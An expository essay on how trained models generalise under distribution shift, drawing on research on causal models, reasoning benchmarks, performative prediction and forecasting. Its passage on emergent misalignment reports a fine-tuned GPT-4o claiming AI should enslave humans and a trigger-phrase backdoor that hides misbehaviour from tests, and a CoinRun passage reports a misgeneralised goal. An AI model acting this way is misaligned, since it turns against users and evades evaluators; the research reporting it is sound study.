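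The assumption about interventions is very demanding. For a smaller set of shifts, Richens and Everitt expect an agent's decisions to still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network that forecasts undisturbed orbits must contain Newton's law. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit both causal directions equally well, as in the hospital records, no learner can be reliably robust without further assumptions.

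### From new conditions to new goals

An agent that acts repeatedly does affect its surroundings, which the first theorem excludes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for this case. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and with fixed probabilities for what follows each action. The agent has to achieve goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

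√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer does this by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which one it pursues. For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error on a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075, and for goals of 1,001 steps it is at most 0.024.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model of their environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about those probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if the choices are perfect. A capable agent with longer goals may also do well without knowing that a rare event can happen. With goals of 101 steps, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability.

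The second theorem covers new goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed, so it complements the first, which covers changes to the environment. Both show what someone could work out from an agent's choices, but not that the network stores a causal model in a readable form or uses one when it acts.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

Trained behaviour can be underspecified too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so its skills had generalised to the new levels but its goal had not, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

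Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned exactly the same rewards in training, so no amount of training on those levels could have favoured the coin. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

Language models can pick up unintended behaviour in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

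When the researchers repeated the training with requests that explained why the user wanted insecure code, such as for a computer security class, the harmful behaviour did not spread. Flawed code without an explanation fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user", while the classroom requests make the second much less plausible. Even after training without explanations, most of the model's answers to the selected questions remained acceptable, so it hadn't simply swapped one goal for another. In a further version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared mainly with the trigger, so tests without it would have missed the problem.

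### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute for the underlying rule is good enough if it agrees with the rule on the cases that will come up in use and people can tell when those cases change. For an almanac of planetary positions, an ellipse is as good as Newton's law and may be more accurate with noisy data. Likewise, the weather models that violated gradient-wind balance still forecast strong cyclones fairly well when their training data included such storms.

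Relying on a substitute for the underlying rule is much riskier when choosing an intervention, because the intervention can change the cue without changing what the cue used to indicate. Fever is a useful sign of infection, but a doctor can't learn from this correlation alone whether lowering the fever will cure the patient. Substitutes are also risky when rare events do serious harm, because a model can miss those events with almost no loss of average accuracy.

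Researchers can sometimes check directly which rule a model has learned, as Nanda and colleagues did for a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, but nobody can yet do this for a whole large model. A more practical test uses cases where the plausible rules give different answers. Ten photographs of animals against misleading backgrounds would show more clearly than 100,000 ordinary ones that the classifier relies on the background. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent had not learned to seek it.

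Such tests work only if someone thinks of the right alternative rule. In CoinRun, one alternative was obvious because the coin never moved. It is much harder to guess that a model trained to write bad code should be asked about the future of humanity. A language model's behaviour can fit so many rules that good conduct on ordinary requests is weak evidence about how it will behave on unusual ones.

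## Language, code and mathematics as repeating sources

A language model trains on text produced by processes that change at very different speeds. Mathematical inference does not change, so 17 × 24 is always 408. The rules of a programming language stay fixed until its maintainers publish a new version. Grammar and common knowledge drift over decades, while prices, officeholders and slang can change within months.

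How fast each source changes determines which kind of shift a model will be exposed to. A multiplication problem that nobody has written down before is at worst a covariate shift, because the rule linking problem to answer is the same. The correct continuation of "A first-class stamp costs" has changed many times over the years, so a new price is a concept shift if the text doesn't give the date. Even if the text does give the date, the training data can't contain next year's price.

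Most documents mix stable processes with changing ones. A model trained two years ago can write about inflation grammatically and calculate percentages correctly, but get current prices wrong.

### How next-token training picks up regularities

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the text "The boxes by the door hold 3 and 4 books, so together they hold 7", grammar makes "hold" likelier than "holds", even though the nearest noun is singular. Common knowledge makes "books" likelier than "rivers", and arithmetic determines the 7. Learning any of these regularities lowers the same penalty, so grammar and arithmetic don't need separate training.

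The reduction varies enormously between regularities. It equals the share of tokens that a regularity affects multiplied by the bits saved on each. Suppose verb agreement affects one token in 20, and knowing it raises the probability of the right form from 0.5 to 0.99. This saves about 0.05 bits per token of training text. If an unusual cipher accounts for one token in a billion, and learning it saves 10 bits on each, the saving is 0.00000001 bits per token. This is about five million times smaller, so gradient descent pushes the model correspondingly less towards learning the cipher.

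Training on common tasks can help a network with a rare task that follows the same rule. A network that had learned to shift letters by any number of places would need hardly any examples of a shift by 12. Researchers can test whether networks learn such general rules by comparing their performance on common and rare versions of the same task.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is common on the internet because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. In one example, GPT-4 correctly turned 328 into 622.4 with the first formula, but with the second it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with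 42% accuracy, compared with 23% for a rare form.

The probability of the correct answer mattered too, even in tasks where it should be irrelevant:

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy with probable text | Accuracy with improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

The first two rows compare probable and improbable correct outputs. The third compares probable and improbable inputs, and input probability generally had less influence.

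Such errors can arise when a model combines the evidence from a coded word's letters with how common each possible word is. Suppose the model decodes letters imperfectly, so the letters alone give odds of 20 to 1 for a rare word over a common one. If the common word appears 1,000 times as often in ordinary text, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for the common word. This method is sensible for predicting ordinary text but bad for decoding a cipher. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to swap each article in a scrambled sentence with the word before it, but GPT-4 rewrote the sentence into something closer to English.

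Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured the effect of frequency on 34 models that connect images and text. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted the training examples in which both the caption and the picture contained each concept. Across five training sets, performance rose roughly as

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency)

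so every equal gain goes with a tenfold increase in examples. If b were 10 percentage points, a concept at 60% would be 1,000 times as common as one at 30%. The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million.

This relation compares different concepts, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if someone collected more pictures of a rare concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, as an obscure bird is harder to name than a dog. However, Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern with entirely synthetic training data, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole pattern.

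GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predate models that write out long reasoning before answering, so McCoy's percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems. Such reasoning has greatly improved results on some unfamiliar tasks. One example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name at its highest reasoning effort. But the foundation argues that a model's reasoning still depends on how well its training covered the subject.

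### Chain-of-thought reasoning when the training data are known

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what large commercial models were trained on, so for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on an artificial language. It has 26 letters and two main operations. "Replace" exchanges each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In a typical problem, the model has to apply two operations in a row and write the steps and the answer.

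On combinations from the training data, the models got everything right. On new combinations the results were strange:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
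| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the training data contained both operations in both positions and lacked only one pairing, but the models failed to carry out that pairing. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the order used in training, and their answers were right only because the two operations give the same result in either order.

Models also failed when the length changed. Those trained on four-letter strings could not handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer. Random changes to the question also reduced accuracy, especially insertions and changes to the letters or the names of the operations. Changes to other words had less effect.

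Zhao and colleagues explain these results through the total variation distance Δ between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They prove that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

where B is the largest possible error. This is only an upper limit. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, so it allows any result from complete failure to perfect success.

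The distance also can't explain one of their own findings. The models generalised quickly to new combinations after fine-tuning on data in which only a 0.00015 share of the cases were previously unseen. Mixing that share into training data that don't otherwise overlap with the test lowers Δ only from 1 to 0.99985. The models must already have learned most of what the new combinations required, and they needed only a few examples to connect it. Coverage therefore matters, but it doesn't have to be dense if the missing cases share parts with the old ones.

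### Do small models represent large ones?

One explanation for these failures is that the models had little chance to learn that operations combine freely. A learner that has seen only three pairings of two operations can memorise each one. Text from the web and code repositories contains operations in so many combinations that memorising each one is much less efficient than learning a general method. A failure after training on a tiny artificial language could therefore disappear in a model with the same architecture but broader training.

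Zhao and colleagues varied the size of their models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights and found similar failures at every size. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the artificial language and saw the same trends. This rules out size alone as the remedy. The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about the effect of broad training, because fine-tuning on narrow data can itself damage a model, as it did the network trained on planetary orbits. The researchers accept that failures in natural language may be subtler and depend more on the task.

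The experiment shows that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps and still get the wrong answer, or get the right answer through faulty steps. Both problems matter for the training method that produced today's reasoning models.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In this method, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt. Training then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. In a common version, the change for each attempt is proportional to

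(R − R̄) ∇ log p(attempt)

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, R̄ is the average over all attempts at the problem, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get a factor of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing.

The model therefore has to be partly competent already. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts will include at least one success 7.7% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, even 1,000 attempts will almost always all fail. This helps explain why the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names two conditions for success with reasoning models: sufficient knowledge of the subject in the original model, and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

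Such training is especially productive when the rule is fixed. There are 810 billion ways to multiply one six-digit number by another, and people have written down very few of them. A program can generate any of these problems and check the answer, which will still be correct when someone uses the model. The same method works for programs with tests and for proofs in a formal language. Training can therefore make cases that were absent from human text in-distribution. A program can't check predictions of next year's prices this way, because those prices aren't known yet.

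A checking program can catch errors only in what it examines. A program that checked only answers would give full marks to the models in the last two rows of Zhao's table, although every chain of steps was wrong. A formal proof checker examines each step and would catch such errors, but software tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could use the same method on a benchmark. They would ask a model for more puzzles of the same type, have it solve them, check the solutions, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the training data may include some very similar to a new one from the private test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, deliberately or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark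 nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's own colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles, but it doesn't show how many.

### Is this why mathematics and code advanced fastest?

Mathematics and code have fixed rules, plenty of training text and exact checks that are easy to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is only about a fifth fewer failures.

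But a program can also check many computer tasks, for example by verifying that a form contains the right entries, so exact feedback alone doesn't determine how fast a field advances. The comparison between 98% and 72.6% is also hard to interpret, because the two tests differ in difficulty and nobody has put them on a common scale.

There are at least two other explanations. Companies have invested heavily in coding, which they can both sell and use themselves, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that investment will decide which fields advance next. Progress is also easier to see where answers are exact. Exact answers in algebra allow a program to train a model and researchers to measure the gain to a tenth of a percentage point, while an equally large improvement in advice or historical judgement could go unnoticed.

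Checkable problems let developers widen coverage far beyond what people have written, and this probably contributed a good deal to progress in mathematics and code. Without a clean test, though, the evidence doesn't show that checking mattered more than money or data. Such a test would give the same starting model the same amount of training in two subjects that it knows equally well, only one of which has exact checks.

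### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make this kind of preparation harder. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers avoided words, cultural symbols and similarity to existing games, and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, geometry, simple physics and characters with goals. They made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

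The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level score is

(min(1.15, h/a))²

so taking twice as many actions earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the 55 games used for testing commercial models, this is roughly what a player would get for completing the first level of four games at human efficiency and nothing else.

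Scores then rose very quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra got that score with the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, Astra reached 99.9%. In one run with this second harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

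The gap between the two harnesses comes from how they handle memory. A player can work out a game's rules correctly and still fail if it loses its conclusions before the next action. OpenAI had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the model's low scores partly to such losses. The model reached 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer.

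### Transfer to new rules, or coverage of similar ones?

On one reading, these models can now learn new rules from brief interaction. Astra's weights didn't change during a game, so it had to infer the mechanics from what it observed. It wrote compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and the planned order of actions. The games were private, and random play almost never completes a level. It is also hard to use fewer actions than people do through trial and error.

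The other reading is that training covered many similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the format was already public when Anthropic developed Opus 5. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. This resembles McCoy's contrast between common and rare versions of a task, in a model three years newer.

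Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single unusual game may be an isolated setback. He added that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less. Neither knows what Anthropic trained on.

Results on the public games are even less informative. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on them, but cautions that newer models may recognise a game from its appearance or behaviour even when the researchers hide its name. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) found that a small model did better after training on more games, which supports the coverage reading in a case where the training data are known.

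Low scores in March may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games at release, completed every level. The text versions were not exact equivalents, and the public games are easier, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in spatial reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perceiving the grids was the obstacle. With software that researchers had tailored to a few public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Both findings could hold if the models could perceive the grids but needed help to reason about them.

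The two readings are closer than they appear. Each game has its own rules, but one studio designed all the games from the same few basic ideas. If we treat each game as one example, a private game can be a new draw from a fairly familiar distribution, as the test systems were for forecasting models trained on thousands of chaotic systems. A model that plays it well has learned new rules in context, using methods that its training may have covered thoroughly.

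Researchers would need games built on different principles, or a model with known training data, to tell which reading is right. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model builds explicit descriptions of the games, but thinks the key open question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to do best where answers can be checked.

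### How language models age

A model's stored knowledge does not change after training, and how quickly its answers go out of date depends on the questions. Suppose officeholders serve five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The share still in office after t years is e^(−t/5), which is 82% after one year and 55% after three. A model that knew every officeholder on the last day of its training would name the wrong person for 45% of the offices three years later, but its accuracy at multiplication would be unchanged. Any single rate of decay measured for a language model therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test.

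Some of a model's answers may be out of date from the start. If a company replaced its chief executive of five years two months before the training data end, the data may cover the old chief executive for 30 times as many months as the new one. A model that favours frequent continuations will tend to give the old name, even though the new one is also in the data. Dates in the text can correct this, but only if the model has learned to give them enough weight.

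Memorised test answers can also make a model appear to age. Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training data end. The older test questions may have been in those data, so accuracy can fall after that date simply because the model can no longer recall the answers. New mathematics problems provide a useful control because the rules of mathematics haven't changed. If accuracy also falls on these problems, and they are no harder than the old ones, changes in the world can't be the cause.

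Developers can reduce ageing by giving the model current documents along with the question. The model then only needs to read and reason, and the rules for both change slowly. This also works for code when a library renames a function after training. The language's own rules still hold, so a model with the new manual can usually write a working program. Without the manual, it will at least get an error message when it runs code that uses the old name.

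## Processes that change when people respond to them

Some processes, unlike a planet's orbit, change because people respond to forecasts about them. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto another road. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Current documents can bring a language model up to date on changes that forecasts didn't cause.

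### When a forecast changes its own target

Suppose a town publishes a forecast of how many thousand people will visit its festival. Ten thousand would come anyway, and each thousand in the forecast attracts e thousand more. If θ is the published forecast, then

attendance = 10 + eθ

An organiser whose records cover only years without a forecast will publish a forecast of 10 thousand. If e = 0.5, 15 thousand people come. The organiser retrains the model on that year and publishes 15, and attendance rises to 17.5. The next forecasts are 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375, and they approach 20, where forecast and outcome agree. If e = 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit. In both cases, every model fits its training data perfectly.

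In the general theory, using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data, D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. For squared error in the festival example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition holds when e lies between −1 and 1.

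If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A road would behave this way if everyone avoided it when it was forecast to be busy and took it when it was forecast to be clear.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose probability of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable because it produces a probability of 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. Raising the forecast to 83.3% raises the probability to 76.7% and lowers the error to 0.1833. The forecast is now too high,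 but its error is smaller because the outcome is more certain. Minimising error can therefore favour models whose forecasts make people's behaviour more predictable.

One fixed rule explains every year if the festival's records include the published forecast as an input. Without it, there appears to be a concept shift each time the town publishes a new number.

### Why traders remove the patterns they use

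The theory assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. Financial markets are a harder case because traders keep learning and compete to act on any forecast that works.

Suppose a share has closed at $100 every Thursday and $101 every Friday for years. Traders who notice this buy on Thursday and sell on Friday, which raises Thursday's price and lowers Friday's. More traders join until the gap barely covers the cost of trading, perhaps 10 cents. A model trained on the old records still predicts a 1% gain, but that prediction was correct only while few people traded on the pattern.

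This is the festival example with negative feedback. Suppose a pattern would yield a gain of 1 per cent if nobody traded on it. If traders act on a forecast gain of θ per cent and their trades reduce the actual gain by cθ percentage points, the remaining gain is 1 − cθ per cent. The stable forecast is then 1/(1 + c) per cent, or 0.1 per cent when c = 9. As traders put more money into the pattern, c grows and the stable gain shrinks. Because c is greater than 1 here, traders who acted fully on each retrained forecast would overshoot the stable gain, but they can reach it by adjusting a little at a time.

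A pattern that predicts gains can persist if the gains compensate investors for risk or are too small to cover trading costs. Volatility, the size of price swings, also remains partly predictable, probably because a forecast of large swings doesn't show whether to buy or sell a share.

Returns, the percentage changes in price, are hard to predict for at least two reasons. Traders remove known patterns, and much of what moves prices is news nobody could have foreseen. A record of prices doesn't show how much each contributes.

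### Thousands of features from twelve months of data

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is. They proved that models with more parameters than observations can do better, and reported evidence from US data.

The slides *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) describe the test. The researchers combined 15 monthly predictors, including interest rates, dividend yields and the previous month's return, using random weights. They applied a sine function to each combination, which gave up to 12,000 features. They fitted a linear model to 12 months of returns, forecast the next month's return, and repeated this through the data from 1926 to 2020. A simulated investor held more of the market when the forecast was higher.

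Performance was worst at around 12 features, where the number of features equals the number of observations, and improved beyond that, as in double descent. The largest models reached an annual Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of that return) of about 0.4. Kelly advises using as many features as one can compute.

The result is surprising because most of the predictors hardly change within a year, while monthly returns are very noisy. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. With more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, and each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble today's. Because the predictors move slowly, the most similar month is usually the latest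 one. The resulting strategy is therefore a form of momentum, which means betting that recent gains will continue. When the predictors fluctuate more, every past month resembles the present less, so the weights shrink and the bets get smaller.

Nagel wrote down a strategy that does this without any training. It gives the last 12 returns weights of 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the result by the variance of the predictors. He compared it with the 12,000-feature model using the information ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but leaves out the return explained by the market's movements. The simple strategy scored 0.39 and the large model 0.26. After Nagel controlled for the simple strategy, the large model's extra return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

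He also checked whether the model had learned from the data that momentum pays. When he altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains, the model still followed a momentum strategy and did badly. When he removed most of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their slow movement and changing volatility, the model did nearly as well as it had with the original data.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found double descent in these forecasts too, but a plain historical average beat even the largest models that fitted the training data exactly. They also showed that the second fall in error can occur when there is no signal to learn. As the number of features grows, the fitted weights shrink, so the model's error falls towards that of the average. In that case the best penalty on the weights is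 infinite, which reduces the model to the average. Improvement with size is therefore evidence of a signal only if the model also beats the historical average.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. Some of the dispute is about what counts as a simple model. According to Nagel, the economist Daniel Buncic found that larger models lost their advantage when he averaged the forecasts from many random sets of features before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model.

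They also disagree with critics about the intercept, a constant term that the original model lacks. According to the Korean seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they say leaving it out keeps the model from simply learning momentum. Guo and colleagues counter that without an intercept, the uncentred features let the forecast follow the historical average. When they centred the features, the forecasting power vanished.

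The critics have the better case on the 12-month result, because a formula with no training reproduces most of it. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns features that do contain a signal. It also doesn't show that large models must fail with longer records or thousands of separate shares. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates a related quantity, a lower bound on how predictable returns truly are, which can exceed what any model learns from limited data.

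### Pretrained models on financial returns

Chronos could forecast unfamiliar chaotic systems from a short context. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested two newer versions of Chronos and three other pretrained models on futures contracts that track two US share indices. The models forecast price changes 5 to 120 minutes ahead from four kinds of input. On data from January 2025 to spring 2026, none of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat a forecast of no change. Some of these data predate the release of the newer models, but none of 120 combinations beat that benchmark on data from September and October 2026, after all the models had come out.

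Their forecasts still looked excellent when judged by correlation, a common measure. Predicted and actual price levels had a correlation above 0.9996 because a price rarely moves far in two hours, and the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation.

To find out what the test could detect, Upadhyay planted artificial patterns in the data. The models recovered part of a strong pattern at five minutes but did worse at 30 minutes. The test could not detect weak patterns. When each move had a 55% chance of repeating the direction of the last, even a forecaster that knew the planted rule failed it. The study therefore rules out large, easy gains but not small ones. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan in advance but kept it on his own system instead of registering it with a third party.

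Small signals can matter more when an investor ranks thousands of shares against one another. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, used daily data from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. In the US test, a simulated investor bought the shares with the highest forecasts each day and bet against those with the lowest. With 512 days of past returns as input, the results before trading costs were:

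| Model | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees | 47% | 6.39 |
| Chronos without further training | 20% | 2.92 |
| Chronos fine-tuned on financial data | close to zero | 0.07 at best |
| Chronos trained from scratch on financial data | 37% | 5.42 |

CatBoost predicted the direction of returns correctly only about 51% of the time, but small advantages add up over thousands of bets. Another model, trained from scratch on a larger global dataset, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62. General pretraining helped much less than training on financial data, so patterns in other time series apparently transfer poorly to returns.

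Trading costs remove most of these gains. A return of 47% a year is less than 0.2% per trading day, and the strategy changes its holdings daily. At a cost of 0.4%, every model for which Rahimikia and colleagues report results after costs had a negative Sharpe ratio. At 0.2%, some of the ratios stayed positive. This fits the idea that traders remove patterns only down to the cost of exploiting them, although the study didn't test that explanation.

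### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating the current level of flu in the United States from what people searched for. Official figures, based on visits to doctors, arrived one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared 50 million common searches with past flu figures and kept 45 for their model. On later data not used for fitting, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

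*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined what went wrong afterwards. The service missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. After Google revised the service, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error in that period was 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the delayed official figures. Combining the search-based estimates with the official figures reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information.

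Part of the problem was there from the start. The original data contained only 1,152 points, from nine regions over a few winters, so the effective sample size was much smaller. With 50 million candidate searches, many will match a few winters by accident, or because they concern something else that happens in winter, such as school basketball.

Lazer and colleagues also point to changes in how people searched. Google had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms, which probably increased the number of flu-related searches by healthy people. News coverage may have done the same. The same number of searches then indicated less flu than before, which is a concept shift. There is little evidence that the published flu estimates themselves changed what people searched for, so the shift wasn't clearly performative.

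### The Fragile Families Challenge

Poor predictions about people don't always mean that their behaviour has changed. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families from a study that had followed American children from birth. The teams used data collected up to the child's ninth year to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills. The organisers gave them the true outcomes for half the families and scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

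The 160 teams used many methods, including modern machine learning. The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than if one predicts the average for everyone. At 0.05 the improvement is less than 3%. A simple model did nearly as well as the best entries with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measurement related to the outcome.

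The families didn't see the predictions, so performative effects can't explain the result. A change of rule can't explain it either, because the training and test families lived through the same years.

### Changed behaviour, missing information and chance

Let x be the recorded variables, z everything else that could in principle have been known at the time, and f(x) the model's prediction of an outcome Y. The expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

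| Part of the error | Meaning | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| E[Var(Y given x, z)] | chance, even with full information | waiting until closer to the event |
| E[(E[Y given x, z] − E[Y given x])²] | missing information | measuring more |
| E[(E[Y given x] − f(x))²] | a wrong rule | more training data, or newer data |

The last row includes changed behaviour if the model learned the old rule. It also includes rules the model had too few examples to learn properly.

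Google Flu Trends did well on its first held-out data and badly years later, which points to the last row. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams' many methods reached a similar maximum accuracy, which suggests that much of the error came from chance and missing information. But the teams had only 2,121 training families for nearly 13,000 variables, so their methods may have missed a better rule. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and concluded that both irreducible error and learning error contribute. Some events happened after the predictors were collected, and the survey had never covered other influences.

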